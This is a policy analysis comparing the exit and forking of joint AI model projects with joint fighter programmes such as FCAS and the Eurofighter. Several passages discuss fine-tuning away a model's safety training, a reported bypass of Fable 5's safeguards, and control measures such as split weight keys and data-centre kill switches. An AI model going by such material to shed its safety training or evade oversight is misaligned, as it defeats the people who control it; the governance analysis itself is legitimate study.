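# Is a jointly trained AI model easier or harder to fork than a joint aircraft?

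## What leaving and forking mean for an aircraft and for an AI model

European states have developed military aircraft together since the 1960s, mostly because a modern combat aircraft costs more than any one of them wants to pay. In a joint project, several states share the cost, work and control of building one product. Since 2025, some researchers and politicians have proposed that states build advanced AI models in the same way. Partners in such projects disagree about what the product should do and who builds which part, and sometimes one leaves and continues alone. How hard that is depends heavily on the product, because a joint fighter is built in factories in several countries, while an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

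Suppose nine countries train a model together and vote on its alignment target, the values and rules of conduct to train into it. One country wants a model that will help its armed forces choose targets, but the others vote for a model that refuses. The outvoted country can accept the result or leave. If it leaves, it must work out what it can take with it and what it must rebuild.

At least one detailed plan provides for votes like this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with nine founding members, including the United States. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Choosing alignment targets counts as a "major decision", which needs two-thirds of the votes, weighted by investment, and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders,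 or six of the nine. A target could therefore be adopted even if three founders voted against it.

### Exit, fork and national derivative

Exit is a partner's departure from a joint project, regardless of what it takes with it. A fork is an exit in which the partner takes a working copy of the joint product and then develops it separately. A state that stops paying for a joint aircraft and buys American fighters instead has exited without forking. The term "fork" comes from software, where programmers unhappy with the direction of an open project can copy its code and continue under a new name.

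A national derivative is a partner's own version of a shared model, made without leaving the project. The engineering can be the same as in a fork: the outvoted state fine-tunes the shared model, training it further on a smaller set of data until it behaves differently. If the project's rules allow this and the state keeps paying its share, the result is a national derivative, and the state still gets the next shared model. If the state has left, the result is a fork, and the state has to provide its own next model. Aircraft programs have a rough counterpart in the Tornado, a strike aircraft that Britain built with West Germany and Italy. Britain developed its own interceptor version and stayed in the program throughout.

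Exit cost is everything a member pays or loses by leaving: fees, forfeited shares, rebuilding and delay. Some of it is industrial and some is set by contract. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) set out how a group of democracies without the United States might reach the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time. He would limit how early members can withdraw their equity, so a state that quits would lose what it put in. Leaving would then be expensive even if copying the product cost nothing.

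### How states build an aircraft together

The air forces first agree on shared requirements, such as range, weight, weapons, whether the aircraft must land on a carrier, and the year the first squadron needs it. A special requirement from one country tends to raise the cost for all. Governments then settle the work-share, the part of the design and production that goes to each country's industry, often in rough proportion to the number of aircraft each plans to buy. For the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build together, British factories make the front fuselage, German factories the centre fuselage, Italian factories the left wing and Spanish factories the right wing. Each country also has its own final assembly line. Building the two wings in different countries adds cost, but each parliament is paying partly for jobs and skills at home, which the work-share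 provides. The Franco-German fighter project had repeated disputes over leadership and work-share before it collapsed.

Each partner in a joint aircraft program gains know-how from the work it does. The company that designs a wing has the drawings, test results, tooling and engineers who understand the design choices. Terms differ between programs, but the other partners typically get the right to use the finished aircraft and a more limited right to make or alter the wing themselves. A partner that leaves therefore keeps what its own industry learned but lacks the know-how for work done by others. Owning finished jets doesn't supply that know-how, because a jet doesn't contain instructions for building another, and many of its spare parts come from the former partners' factories.

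### How developers make a model

A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers. In pretraining, the long and costly first stage, computers process trillions of words of text and adjust the numbers to make the model better at predicting what comes next. The resulting numbers are the weights, and the model at this point is a base model. It has learned languages, facts and programming, but it mostly continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse requests. To change this, developers post-train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). They introduce the alignment target mostly during post-training.

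These stages involve a good deal of skilled work. OpenEuroLLM, a joint European project that trains open models on supercomputers in several countries, lists the steps in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*. Its engineers prepare data, cut the text into tokens (word fragments), run scaling experiments, and train a model with 9 billion weights and another with 32 billion. They also watch the large run in case something breaks, and one of them, Thomas van Osch of the Dutch computing organisation SURF, has "model babysitter" in his job title.

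None of this effort makes the result hard to copy. EUROPA, a European model that should come out in 2027, will have about 500 billion weights, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file comes to one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes chips with enough fast memory to hold all the weights at once. Nvidia's H100 chip comes with 80 gigabytes, so a single running copy needs at least 13 of them, or two ordinary AI servers. A whole civil service would need many more, but the hardware exists. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the computing power of the G7 countries without the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025. (The American figure was 1,079,000.)

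Training a successor is much more expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the chip cluster behind it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Leicht points out that beyond the final run, a developer needs computing power for research experiments, for the AI coding agents that speed up its researchers, and for post-training, which has become much more expensive since 2025. He guesses that a serious attempt would take about 3 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips over four years, at $275–300 billion, within a total budget of about $500 billion. He says he is no expert on chips and vouches only for the order of magnitude, but that is enough to compare a couple of servers with millions of chips.

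### What a leaver needs

To continue alone, a leaver needs the product or its design, the know-how behind it, and the capacity to produce and improve it.

| | Joint aircraft | Joint AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Product or design | Finished aircraft, drawings and software, with the drawings spread over several national companies | The weights, in one file |
| Know-how | Engineers and test records, split along the work-share | Researchers, training recipes, records of what failed |
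| Capacity to produce and improve | Factories, tooling, suppliers, test ranges | Chips, data centres and electricity, a few to run the model and a great many to train the next one |

An aircraft design is worth little without a factory to build it. A model's weights are useful almost immediately, and they can be copied cheaply and perfectly. But the weights contain no readable record of how they were produced, so a partner that leaves with a copy can run and fine-tune the model but may still not know how to train its successor. That knowledge is with the staff and in their records, and some of the staff may prefer to stay.

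So the country that lost the vote would leave with the entire product if it holds the file. It would also bring home any of its researchers willing to come and keep the data centres on its own soil. But it may not hold the file in a usable form. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder only a part, so that decryption needs the consent of two-thirds of them. Three outvoted founders could not decrypt the weights with their three parts. The country's chips may also depend on someone else's goodwill. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese initiative to build models for robots and industry, whose planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips would remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

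### Joint AI projects and the Fable 5 cut-off

In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues, many of them at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed that mid-sized economies pool chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together, and named Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan also want an "Airbus for AI", after the company that European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Airbus is a less demanding precedent than a joint fighter, because the owners of an airliner business do not have to agree on whom the aircraft may be used to attack. Forethought's plan of January 2026, "Intelsat for AGI", borrows from the international body that ran early communications satellites, and would give the United States 52% of the votes.

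In June 2026, a US government order showed that people who depend on American models can lose access to them. The American company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. On 12 June, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An Associated Press story, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026), described the controls as Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The government lifted the controls on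 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The cut-off lasted less than three weeks and had a domestic motive, but that did little to reassure people abroad. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) treated the American "kill switch"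 as no longer hypothetical. Leicht published *The Moonshot* within days of the cut-off, naming the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely first members of his coalition. But Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, that Europe might do better with smaller and more efficient models than with an all-out race.

Foreign users of Fable 5 had none of the three things a leaver needs. They could only send requests and receive answers, while the weights stayed with Anthropic, under American law. A partner in a joint project with its own copy of the weights and its own chips could have kept running the model. This protection from a kill switch is a large part of the appeal of joint projects, but it also makes them easy to fork, because a partner that left would take the same copy with it.

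Two of the joint efforts that aim at the frontier have moved past the proposal stage. One is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn that includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer Society. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announces that it won an EU competition to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The announcement came a week after the American order, but the competition had opened in February, so the order cannot have prompted the competition. 葉 reports that the prize is up to a year's use of 2.5% of the computing capacity in the EU's supercomputer network. Since the consortium will release the model openly, outsiders will be able to copy it as easily as members.

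The other is *Project Tapestry*, run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. The coalition plans a shared base model and "sovereign derivatives" that each partner would own and control. In a first trial, which finished on 1 September 2026, sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together by exchanging weights while keeping their data on site. When one site dropped off the network, the others went on training from the latest weights they had. This was a technical fault rather than a political walk-out, but a fork would look more or less the same from inside the project. A partner that left such a project would keep the shared weights and its own data, but lose the benefit of the other partners' data from then on. The coalition hopes to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and will attempt frontier scale in summer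 2027 at the earliest, if it finds the chips, data and money.

No intergovernmental frontier model exists, so no state has yet left a partnership with one. EUROPA's known members are a company and research institutes, and Tapestry's results so far come from small trials. In September 2026 Brookings still described the relevant strengths of countries such as Japan, South Korea and the EU members as "fragmented across national projects". The evidence therefore has to come from cases that are only partly similar. Joint aircraft involve governments with parliaments, armies and industries to protect, but aircraft are very hard to copy. Open models and other software are easy to copy, but those who fork them are mostly companies and volunteers, who have less to lose by falling out than allied governments do.

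## The main views on how easy forking is and what it does to a partnership

Few people have written about forking a jointly trained model. Those who plan such projects mostly discuss how to found, fund and govern them, and give departures a footnote or a sentence on "defection". But their designs imply views on how easy forking would be. If a decryption key is split among nine governments, a government that leaves can't decrypt the model alone, whereas a partner with its own copy could leave and keep using it.

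The proposals can be read as containing four views. Some authors fear forks because forking is easy, and others welcome them for the same reason. A third group implies that a partner can easily take a copy of the model but would find it hard to leave a frontier program. A fourth treats the ease of forking as something the founders choose, in which case the comparison with aircraft has no fixed answer. The views overlap, and some plans support more than one.

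### Forking is easy and dangerous

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the Forethought plan for a project with nine founders. He wants the project to hold a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time. He is thinking of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. During that period, a developer without close rivals could slow down or pause for a few months at a time, hold back the most dangerous uses, and protect its weights much more easily than a developer with a rival right behind it.

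MacAskill doesn't discuss forks by that name, but he would probably dislike them because a fork immediately creates a rival that starts with the project's best model.

His plan would make it hard for a country that left to go much further. Members would agree not to use more than 10^27 operations to train any model unless the project approved. They would also accept oversight to show that the new model couldn't automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project that kept to the limit would get a fraction of the profits and could buy access to some of its models. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade, presumably including any that left to train their own frontier model.

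Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computation that pretraining does. A partner who left with a copy of the model could therefore change its behavior without coming near the limit of 10^27 operations, unless the project also counted the computation already used to train the base model. MacAskill's draft treaty addresses this case with a demanding definition: a model is "secure" only if nobody can steal it and nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe one.

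MacAskill wants to guard against the United States, which would have half of the project's data centres on its soil. He worries that it might take full control of them once the project had built AGI. He would therefore give the leaders of all founding members kill switches for the data centres, as well as their parts of the split key. In the notes to a newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the United States might not accept this. He offers a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement.

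His focus on the largest member makes sense for forks too, because the partner with the most votes may be more dangerous if it leaves than the one that lost the vote. New Zealand could run a copy of the model on a few servers. The United States could train the next one, although even it depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands to make its chips.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about international projects since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI-driven research will speed up progress only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right, a few months without rivals are worth less, and a fork does less harm.

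Ben Goertzel writes directly about "forkability" in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, which describes an open AI network that he and his colleagues at SingularityNET are trying to build on computers all over the world. He is normally happy for people to fork his work, nearly all of which is open source. He makes an exception for a system on its way to superintelligence, because someone could copy part of it, "fine-tune out the beneficial goals" and train in selfish ones. The outvoted country that wants help choosing targets would do much the same on a smaller scale, by keeping the model's skills and training out its refusals.

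Weights and methods can also spread without anyone leaving. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed the satellite organisation Intelsat as the template for a joint AGI project. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. A reader objected online that a multilateral project could hardly prevent this spread, and that this might be reason enough to reject the idea, regardless of its other merits.

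Hadshar agreed that diffusion was an important issue, but replied that some of it might be good because it keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. To limit the rest, she said, a project could admit few members, impose strict security on contractors and governments, and share less than Intelsat did, for example by giving founders only encrypted parts of the weights. She also passed on MacAskill's point that countries in a joint project have less reason to develop their own frontier models, and perhaps release them openly. Abecassis and colleagues go a little further and count wider diffusion among the benefits of a partnership. A single state can easily keep a technology to itself, they argue, but a blanket refusal to share is harder to sustain when members have different interests.

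Hadshar's reply is good as far as it goes, but a project that withholds the weights from its members denies them much of the access to technology that might attract them. By Forethought's own account, European states joined Intelsat mainly for such access and for a say in how the system was run. Intelsat's history doesn't settle whether diffusion is fatal to a partnership. Its early rules banned separate regional systems, its later ones allowed them, and by the 1980s it was competing with several, including Europe's Eutelsat. The founders had expected the American technical lead to shrink in any case. Intelsat lasted until 2001, when its owners privatised it, partly because of competition and partly because the Cold War was over.

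### Forking is easy and useful

The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry has nearly the opposite aim. According to its technical site, countries, companies and individuals need AI with "the right to exit, and the ability to operate independently". At the launch in April 2026, its chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn, described a shared base that each participant can extend in ways it will "fully own and control" (AI Alliance announcement).

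About 30 researchers and partners worked out the first version of the design in Paris in May 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), it runs in a cycle:

1. A central team prepares a base model and sends it to the partners. The project will adopt an existing open model at first and wants to move to bases of its own when it has enough computing power, data and experience.
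2. Each partner trains its copy further on its own data and its own computers.
3. The partner can send back the resulting changes to the weights. The data stay at home.
4. Reviewers check the changes, and the central team merges the ones they accept into the base.
5. The improved base goes out to everyone, and the cycle begins again.

Any partner can also make its own derivative of the base. The partner does its own post-training, including the safety training, and decides what the model should refuse. Nguyễn calls this arrangement "N+1", for one shared base and any number of national or industrial versions. The AI Alliance promises on its event page that a partner's choices of values won't flow back into the shared base.

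Partners can also choose how much of their data to expose. They may publish it, let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it, keep it at home and share only the weight changes, or use it solely in a derivative that the consortium never sees. If a partner leaves, the base model keeps what it has already learned from that partner's data. Dean Wampler, who co-leads the architecture, wants a versioned record of contributions so that the consortium can roll back individual changes. In principle, the remaining partners could then remove a departing partner's work, but later training will have built on it, so the removal may not be clean.

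Nguyễn calls the underlying principle "anti-capture": "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you" because someone else changed strategy. He doesn't want partners to rely on contracts for this protection, so the design gives each partner a working model from the start.

Under such a scheme, the vote that divided the nine countries might never take place. The country that wants a model for targeting could train its own, the others could train theirs to refuse, and all of them could keep improving the base together. National derivatives would take the place of a fork. The design makes little sense without the belief that the freedom to leave will keep partners in, though the AI Alliance doesn't say this explicitly.

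However, partners may object to what another partner does with a model they helped pay for. A government that voted against AI targeting on principle won't be much reassured that only its neighbor's version does it. Tapestry avoids disputes over a common alignment target by not having one, but partners then have no veto over each other's versions. MacAskill would be unlikely to accept this for AGI, since every partner would hold a complete model that it could retrain as it liked.

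Influence is another reason to stay and contribute. The AI Alliance wants the shared base to be open, so a partner that left could presumably still download the next version, but it would lose influence over how that version is made. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who advises the project, complains that with today's open models "Most of the world downloads the result" and almost no one shapes the process. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) makes a related argument about safety. Members of a partnership have a say in whether developers reward honesty during training and how quickly they push ahead, while a state that merely has access to a model does not. The paper claims only that members get the chance to make partnerships careful, not that partnerships are careful by default.

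Influence may be enough to keep some partners in the project. Ayah Bdeir of Current AI, a group that funds public-interest AI, told the Paris workshop to think of the project as a potluck rather than a race, with each guest bringing something different. But this requires enough partners who contribute. Tapestry's consortium so far consists of universities, companies, non-profits and India's publicly funded BharatGen program, and nobody has tried the arrangement with governments that disagree about weapons.

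### A copy is easy to take, but a frontier program is hard to leave

Leicht gives a long list of what a middle-power project would need to build a frontier system, then says of the result, "That helps for about three months." American developers stay at the frontier because they sell their models to enormous markets and reinvest the proceeds. A new project would have no such income at first, so its governments would have to keep paying. Leicht doesn't discuss forks, but one can readily infer from his argument that a state that leaves with the weights has the current model and must find the money for all the later ones.

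If nine equal partners shared Leicht's $500 billion over four years, each would pay about $56 billion. A partner that left and wanted a program of the same size would have to pay the full $500 billion for a model that serves one country. Real shares would be unequal, but even the largest partner would face a steep increase. Leicht puts personnel at about $65 billion of the total, for some 3,000 technical staff and a much smaller group of highly paid researchers and founders.

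Abecassis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a European perspective. The expense lies in staying competitive, because each generation of models takes several training runs, many experiments and a good number of failed approaches. They doubt that any mid-sized country could keep this up alone without something like a war economy. Antoine Bosselut, who works on the Swiss model Apertus, similarly advised the Tapestry workshop to build data and testing systems that will serve the second and third models as well as the first. On a personal blog, Voss distinguishes the right to fork a model, which developers sometimes grant, from the ability to rebuild it, which almost nobody has.

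Leaving also hurts the partners who stay. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that new training methods let data centres in different countries work on one model but don't create more chips. If a country with large data centres withdraws them, both it and the remaining partners have fewer chips than they need.

This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that easy copying means easy forking, but it has some weaknesses. One is that a copied model can itself be put to work. Leicht expects AI agents to make up most of the workforce at frontier developers in 2027, and he thinks a new project would struggle to get good ones, because American companies may refuse to sell them to a competitor. He sets aside $3 billion to rent foreign agents for the first 18 months. A partner that left with a frontier model's weights would have such agents from its first day, if it had the chips to run them.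 Its agents would fall behind the joint project's newer ones, but it would start with more than Leicht's coalition does.

The leaver may also not want to compete at the frontier. Leicht thinks a sovereign project that misses the frontier isn't worth having, at least in the crisis that would justify building one. Yet he grants that a model some way behind can give secure access where top performance doesn't matter, and that its owner can specialise it on confidential data without limit. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing". A state that left over a single military use might be content with an aging copy for quite a while, particularly if its likely enemies had nothing better. The cost of a frontier program would deter it much less than it would deter a state that wanted to rival the American companies.

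Some members can also leave without forking the project and continuing alone. Leicht worries that Washington would lure away individual partners, for example by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. The high cost of continuing alone wouldn't deter a partner that left this way, but losing its equity might.

### Ease of forking is a design choice

What a departing member keeps depends on how the founders share the model. In a note, Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the founders might license the models, have a central body run them and give members access, release them to the world, or combine these approaches. If a central body ran the models, a departing member would take none with it, while a partner leaving a joint fighter programme at least keeps its jets and its own factories' skills. If the founders released the models to the world, the departing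 member would have a complete, working copy, which no aircraft partner gets.

If that is right, whether a joint model is easier to fork than a joint aircraft depends on the model project and, to a lesser degree, on the aircraft. MacAskill and Nguyễn agree on this, even though one wants to make copying hard and the other wants to guarantee it. Both also prefer technical barriers to promises.

Goertzel has the most elaborate scheme for making a system hard to fork. His network would reason in logical steps, and its most valuable part would be a learned controller that picks each step from a vast number of options. He proposes to split the controller into encrypted shares on many machines. The machines would calculate each choice jointly and reveal only that choice, so no machine would ever hold the whole controller in readable form.

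Goertzel also states the goal as a condition on two quantities: the capability of the whole network, Cap(W), and the most capability that a thief with a given budget and time could extract and run, Fork(W). The design works if Fork(W) stays below θ, the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe, even when Cap(W) is far above θ. He expects this to sacrifice little performance, because there are many good methods of choosing the next step. If designers consider only methods within a small margin ε of the best and choose the one that is hardest to extract, they lose at most ε.

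The idea is clever but a long way from a working defense. Goertzel lists several problems: an attacker could train an imitation on the network's answers, a carelessly kept log file could expose the controller, and a young network wouldn't have the protection yet. The idea also fits an ordinary language model less well, since its skills are spread through its weights rather than held in one small controller. Goertzel would encrypt only a thin layer of his system because encrypted computation takes a lot of computing power. He is mostly thinking of thieves, but in a partnership of states, those who might leave hold their shares legitimately, and enough of them leaving together could take the controller with them.

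A partnership's design can also determine who is hurt when a member leaves. *Programmable Sovereignty*, published by the Portulans Institute, considers what happens when the powerful side withdraws its chips or models. It recommends that dependent countries keep a minimal fallback, mainly pooled computing power, so that withdrawal harms the side that withdraws instead of being catastrophic for the rest. The same reasoning applies to a joint project with one dominant member. If the others had enough to carry on without that member, they could accept its freedom to leave, and it would have less to gain by threatening them.

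Still, founders only partly control how hard forking is. They can decide who holds the weights and what a partner forfeits by leaving, but they can't make chips cheap or stop other developers from overtaking an old model.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement turns on questions of fact, and the authors have rarely tried to answer them.

- **What did it cost to leave a joint aircraft?** Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" use aircraft as a model of lasting cooperation. If partners left such programs cheaply, or took a good deal with them, the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks.
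- **How fast does a copied model age?** Leicht's three months is a guess about an advantage over competitors. The copy goes on working after that, and the loss depends on what its owner needs it for.
- **How deep does retraining reach?** Tapestry's derivatives and Goertzel's nightmare rest on the same assumption, that a new owner can replace a model's values by fine-tuning it. MacAskill's "secure" model requires that someone can prevent this.
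- **What do staff carry with them?** An encrypted file protects the weights but not what the researchers remember. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets far more than on patents, so much of what matters is in people's heads.
- **How do exit costs change behavior before anyone leaves?** A majority might treat a partner with a credible way out more generously, or it might face a threat to leave in every dispute. High costs might force compromises, or frighten states away from joining.
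- **Can founders really set those costs?** A penalty works only if the remaining members enforce it. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments once a single member has gained a decisive advantage, which is also when that member would have the least need of its partners.

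## What it cost partners to leave or copy joint aircraft

Partners have left joint combat aircraft programs before anyone had built a prototype, midway through development, and after their factories had started delivering parts. China, a customer rather than a partner, kept building a Russian fighter without Russia's consent. The costs varied enormously, depending mostly on how late the partner left and whether its own companies could already build a complete aircraft.

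### The end of the Franco-German fighter

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The three countries wanted a fighter that would replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040, fly with drones, and exchange data through a secure network called the combat cloud. The last cost estimates were €80–100 billion, according to Müller and Issel's *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed*. Dassault, which makes the Rafale, was to lead work on the fighter, and Airbus on the larger drones and the cloud.

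France, Germany and Spain were each responsible for a third of the work on the FCAS fighter. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so it had two-thirds of the work, while Dassault, which was supposed to lead the aircraft's development, had one-third. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, wanted to choose the subcontractors and divide the work himself. Instead, Dassault and the German and Spanish arms of Airbus all had to agree, so any of them could hold up a decision. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault 2026), a brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, attributes much of the paralysis to this need for unanimity and little of it to Trappier's complaint about being outnumbered.

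The companies also fought over know-how. Airbus's military arm hoped to learn more from Dassault about building fighters, especially what Tran (2026), in *Coalition of the Unwilling*, called the "know why" behind the "know how". Dassault was reluctant to hand over sensitive data and patents, which was sensible because it might have to compete with Airbus later. Anything Airbus learned would have made it easier for Germany to leave.

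France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither capability. In early 2026 Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, proposed two versions of the fighter, similar to national derivatives. But a carrier jet needs a stronger undercarriage and has to keep its weight down, so the two versions might have shared much less than two fine-tuned copies of a model do. Macron insisted on one fighter. Archambault mostly blames the governments, because nine years into the project they still disagreed about what the aircraft was for.

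In March 2026 a French and a German mediator tried and failed to rescue the project. Macron and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, discussed it again at a summit in Montenegro and concluded that they couldn't break the deadlock, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026). Their officials announced the end of the joint fighter on 8 June.

By then the partners had spent between 3% and 5% of the estimated cost. A French deputy put the spending at €3 billion in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, and Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) put it at €4 billion. Tran's figures support the lower number. The study phase that the companies were finishing in March was worth €3.2 billion. The next contract, for a flying demonstrator and two drones, would have raised the total to almost €5 billion, but the companies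 never signed it.

The partners had lost much more time than money. The study phase began only on 28 April 2023, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, and the late start had already pushed the end of the demonstrator phase to 2028 or 2029.

#### What survived

Officially, the combat cloud survived the end of the joint fighter project. In AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), a German official called it the actual core of the system, but Trappier told French senators that "A cloud is just water vapour". Rinke's sources said the two governments were looking for a way to keep the FCAS name so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead.

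Archambault thinks talk of parts of the project continuing is "illusory". The engine, the sensors and the cloud each had to fit the fighter, and work on them stopped when work on the fighter did. The contracts for them have expired or soon will. The companies can reuse some of their work, but for new goals and possibly with new teams.

The engine is a good example because the companies building it got on well. France's Safran and Germany's MTU set up an equally owned joint venture, with MTU responsible for the front of the engine and Safran for the rear. They settled the design, testing and maintenance work in advance, which left less to quarrel about. But this division has given each company experience of only half an engine. Safran already makes complete fighter engines for the Rafale, while MTU has always built them with partners, so MTU has more to lose if the venture ends.

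#### Going alone, or not

Dassault had long said that it didn't need the others. Trappier said "The answer is yes" when asked in September 2025 whether it could build the fighter alone (AFP, *France's Dassault says can build European fighter jet without Germany*, 2025). In March 2026 he said that a French fighter would cost less than €50 billion. A financial analyst told Tran that this came to about €3 billion a year over 15 years. Dassault could afford that with its income from the Rafale, the analyst said, but the French budget was in worse shape.

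A third of €80–100 billion is €27–33 billion, so going alone at €50 billion would cost France roughly one and a half to two times its share of the joint project. But the joint estimate also covered drones and the cloud, while *Dassault's summer pivot* (Barone, 2026) describes the €50 billion as research and development only. If so, production would cost extra. Trappier also had an obvious interest in giving a low number while he was demanding control.

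He became more cautious once the project was over. In *France's Dassault open to cooperation after fighter programme collapse*, Loeve and Hepher quote him telling the Senate on 1 July that Dassault and its French partners had the technical ability to build the fighter, but "I am not saying we necessarily have the financial means to do it alone". His fallback was a "Super Rafale". By late July Dassault was discussing a French demonstrator with the government. Barone reports that it could fly around 2031 if the government decides before the next presidential election, and that the fighter could still enter service in 2040. On that schedule, the demonstrator would fly a year or two later than the one planned under FCAS, which was due to fly in 2029 or 2030.

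Germany is worse off. Within days of the collapse, Airbus and seven other companies, including MTU and the missile maker MBDA, formed "Team Gen 6" and offered to build a fighter. They asked the government for contracts by the second half of 2026, according to SpaceWar's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Michael Schoellhorn, the head of Airbus's defense division, said even they weren't asking Germany to build it without partners. In November, the defense minister, Boris Pistorius, ruled out building one alone because he didn't think German industry could manage it, the news agency dpa reported in *Pistorius* (2026).

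This leaves Germany two options. It could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are building a fighter for 2035, or Airbus could develop a fighter for the early 2040s with other Europeans, probably Spain and perhaps Sweden's Saab. In an internal paper that leaked in October, defense ministry officials preferred Sweden and Spain, and suggested flying Saab's Gripen E until the new aircraft was ready. But Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, points out that Germany would then have to rebuild its government structures, industrial partnerships and development work, and that Sweden hasn't yet taken some of the planning steps that Germany already took with France.

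GCAP has those structures, but its members may not want to reopen them. In November the *Financial Times* reported that Italy's defense minister opposed an equal role for Germany and would offer it observer status, with no part in the design. The Italian government denied this and called observer status a first step to full membership. In *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, Linnemann (2026) doubts the denial because both Italy and Japan had reacted coolly when Britain courted Germany. Pistorius intends to choose by the end of March 2027.

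As of December 2026, nobody has forked FCAS, because there was no aircraft to fork. The breakup left France with a company that can design a whole fighter and Germany looking for a new partner.

### France had done this before

In December 1983 the air staffs of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain agreed on outline requirements for a common fighter. France wanted a lighter aircraft that could also fly from carriers, and it wanted Dassault to lead the design. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France, and Spain joined them a few weeks later. Their aircraft became the Eurofighter Typhoon.

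France gave up very little by leaving, because the five countries had produced only studies. Dassault was already building a demonstrator, the Rafale A, which flew in July 1986, less than a year after the split and a month before the British demonstrator. Dassault had been building Mirage fighters for three decades, and French companies made engines, radars and missiles. In 2025, the chairman of an Assemblée nationale committee said Dassault had delivered more than 10,000 military and civil aircraft in a century (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2025)). Few of the states that might join an AI project have comparable experience and domestic suppliers.

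Even so, France needed American engines for its first few years alone, despite its long record of making fighter engines. The Rafale A first flew with General Electric's F404 because the French M88 wasn't ready, and it didn't fly with even one M88 until 1990.

The production aircraft was late and expensive. France had planned to put it in service in 1996, but the navy got its first squadron in 2001 and the air force in 2006. French carriers relied on American Crusaders, a 1950s design, until the end of 1999. In a 2013 budget report, the French Senate put the program's total cost to the state at €45.9 billion for 286 aircraft, or about €160 million each including development.

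The countries that stayed in the partnership had similar delays and costs, so France's can't all be blamed on leaving. In 2011 Britain's National Audit Office found that the Typhoon had entered service about four and a half years late. The cost of developing and buying 160 aircraft had reached £20.2 billion, which is £126 million each, or roughly €145 million at the time. The British and French figures aren't strictly comparable. France has also ordered fewer than 286 Rafales so far, so its real cost per aircraft is probably higher. Still, the difference is surprisingly small for a country that paid for the whole design instead of a share. Much of the delay to both aircraft came from budget cuts after the Cold War, which would have affected France even if it had stayed.

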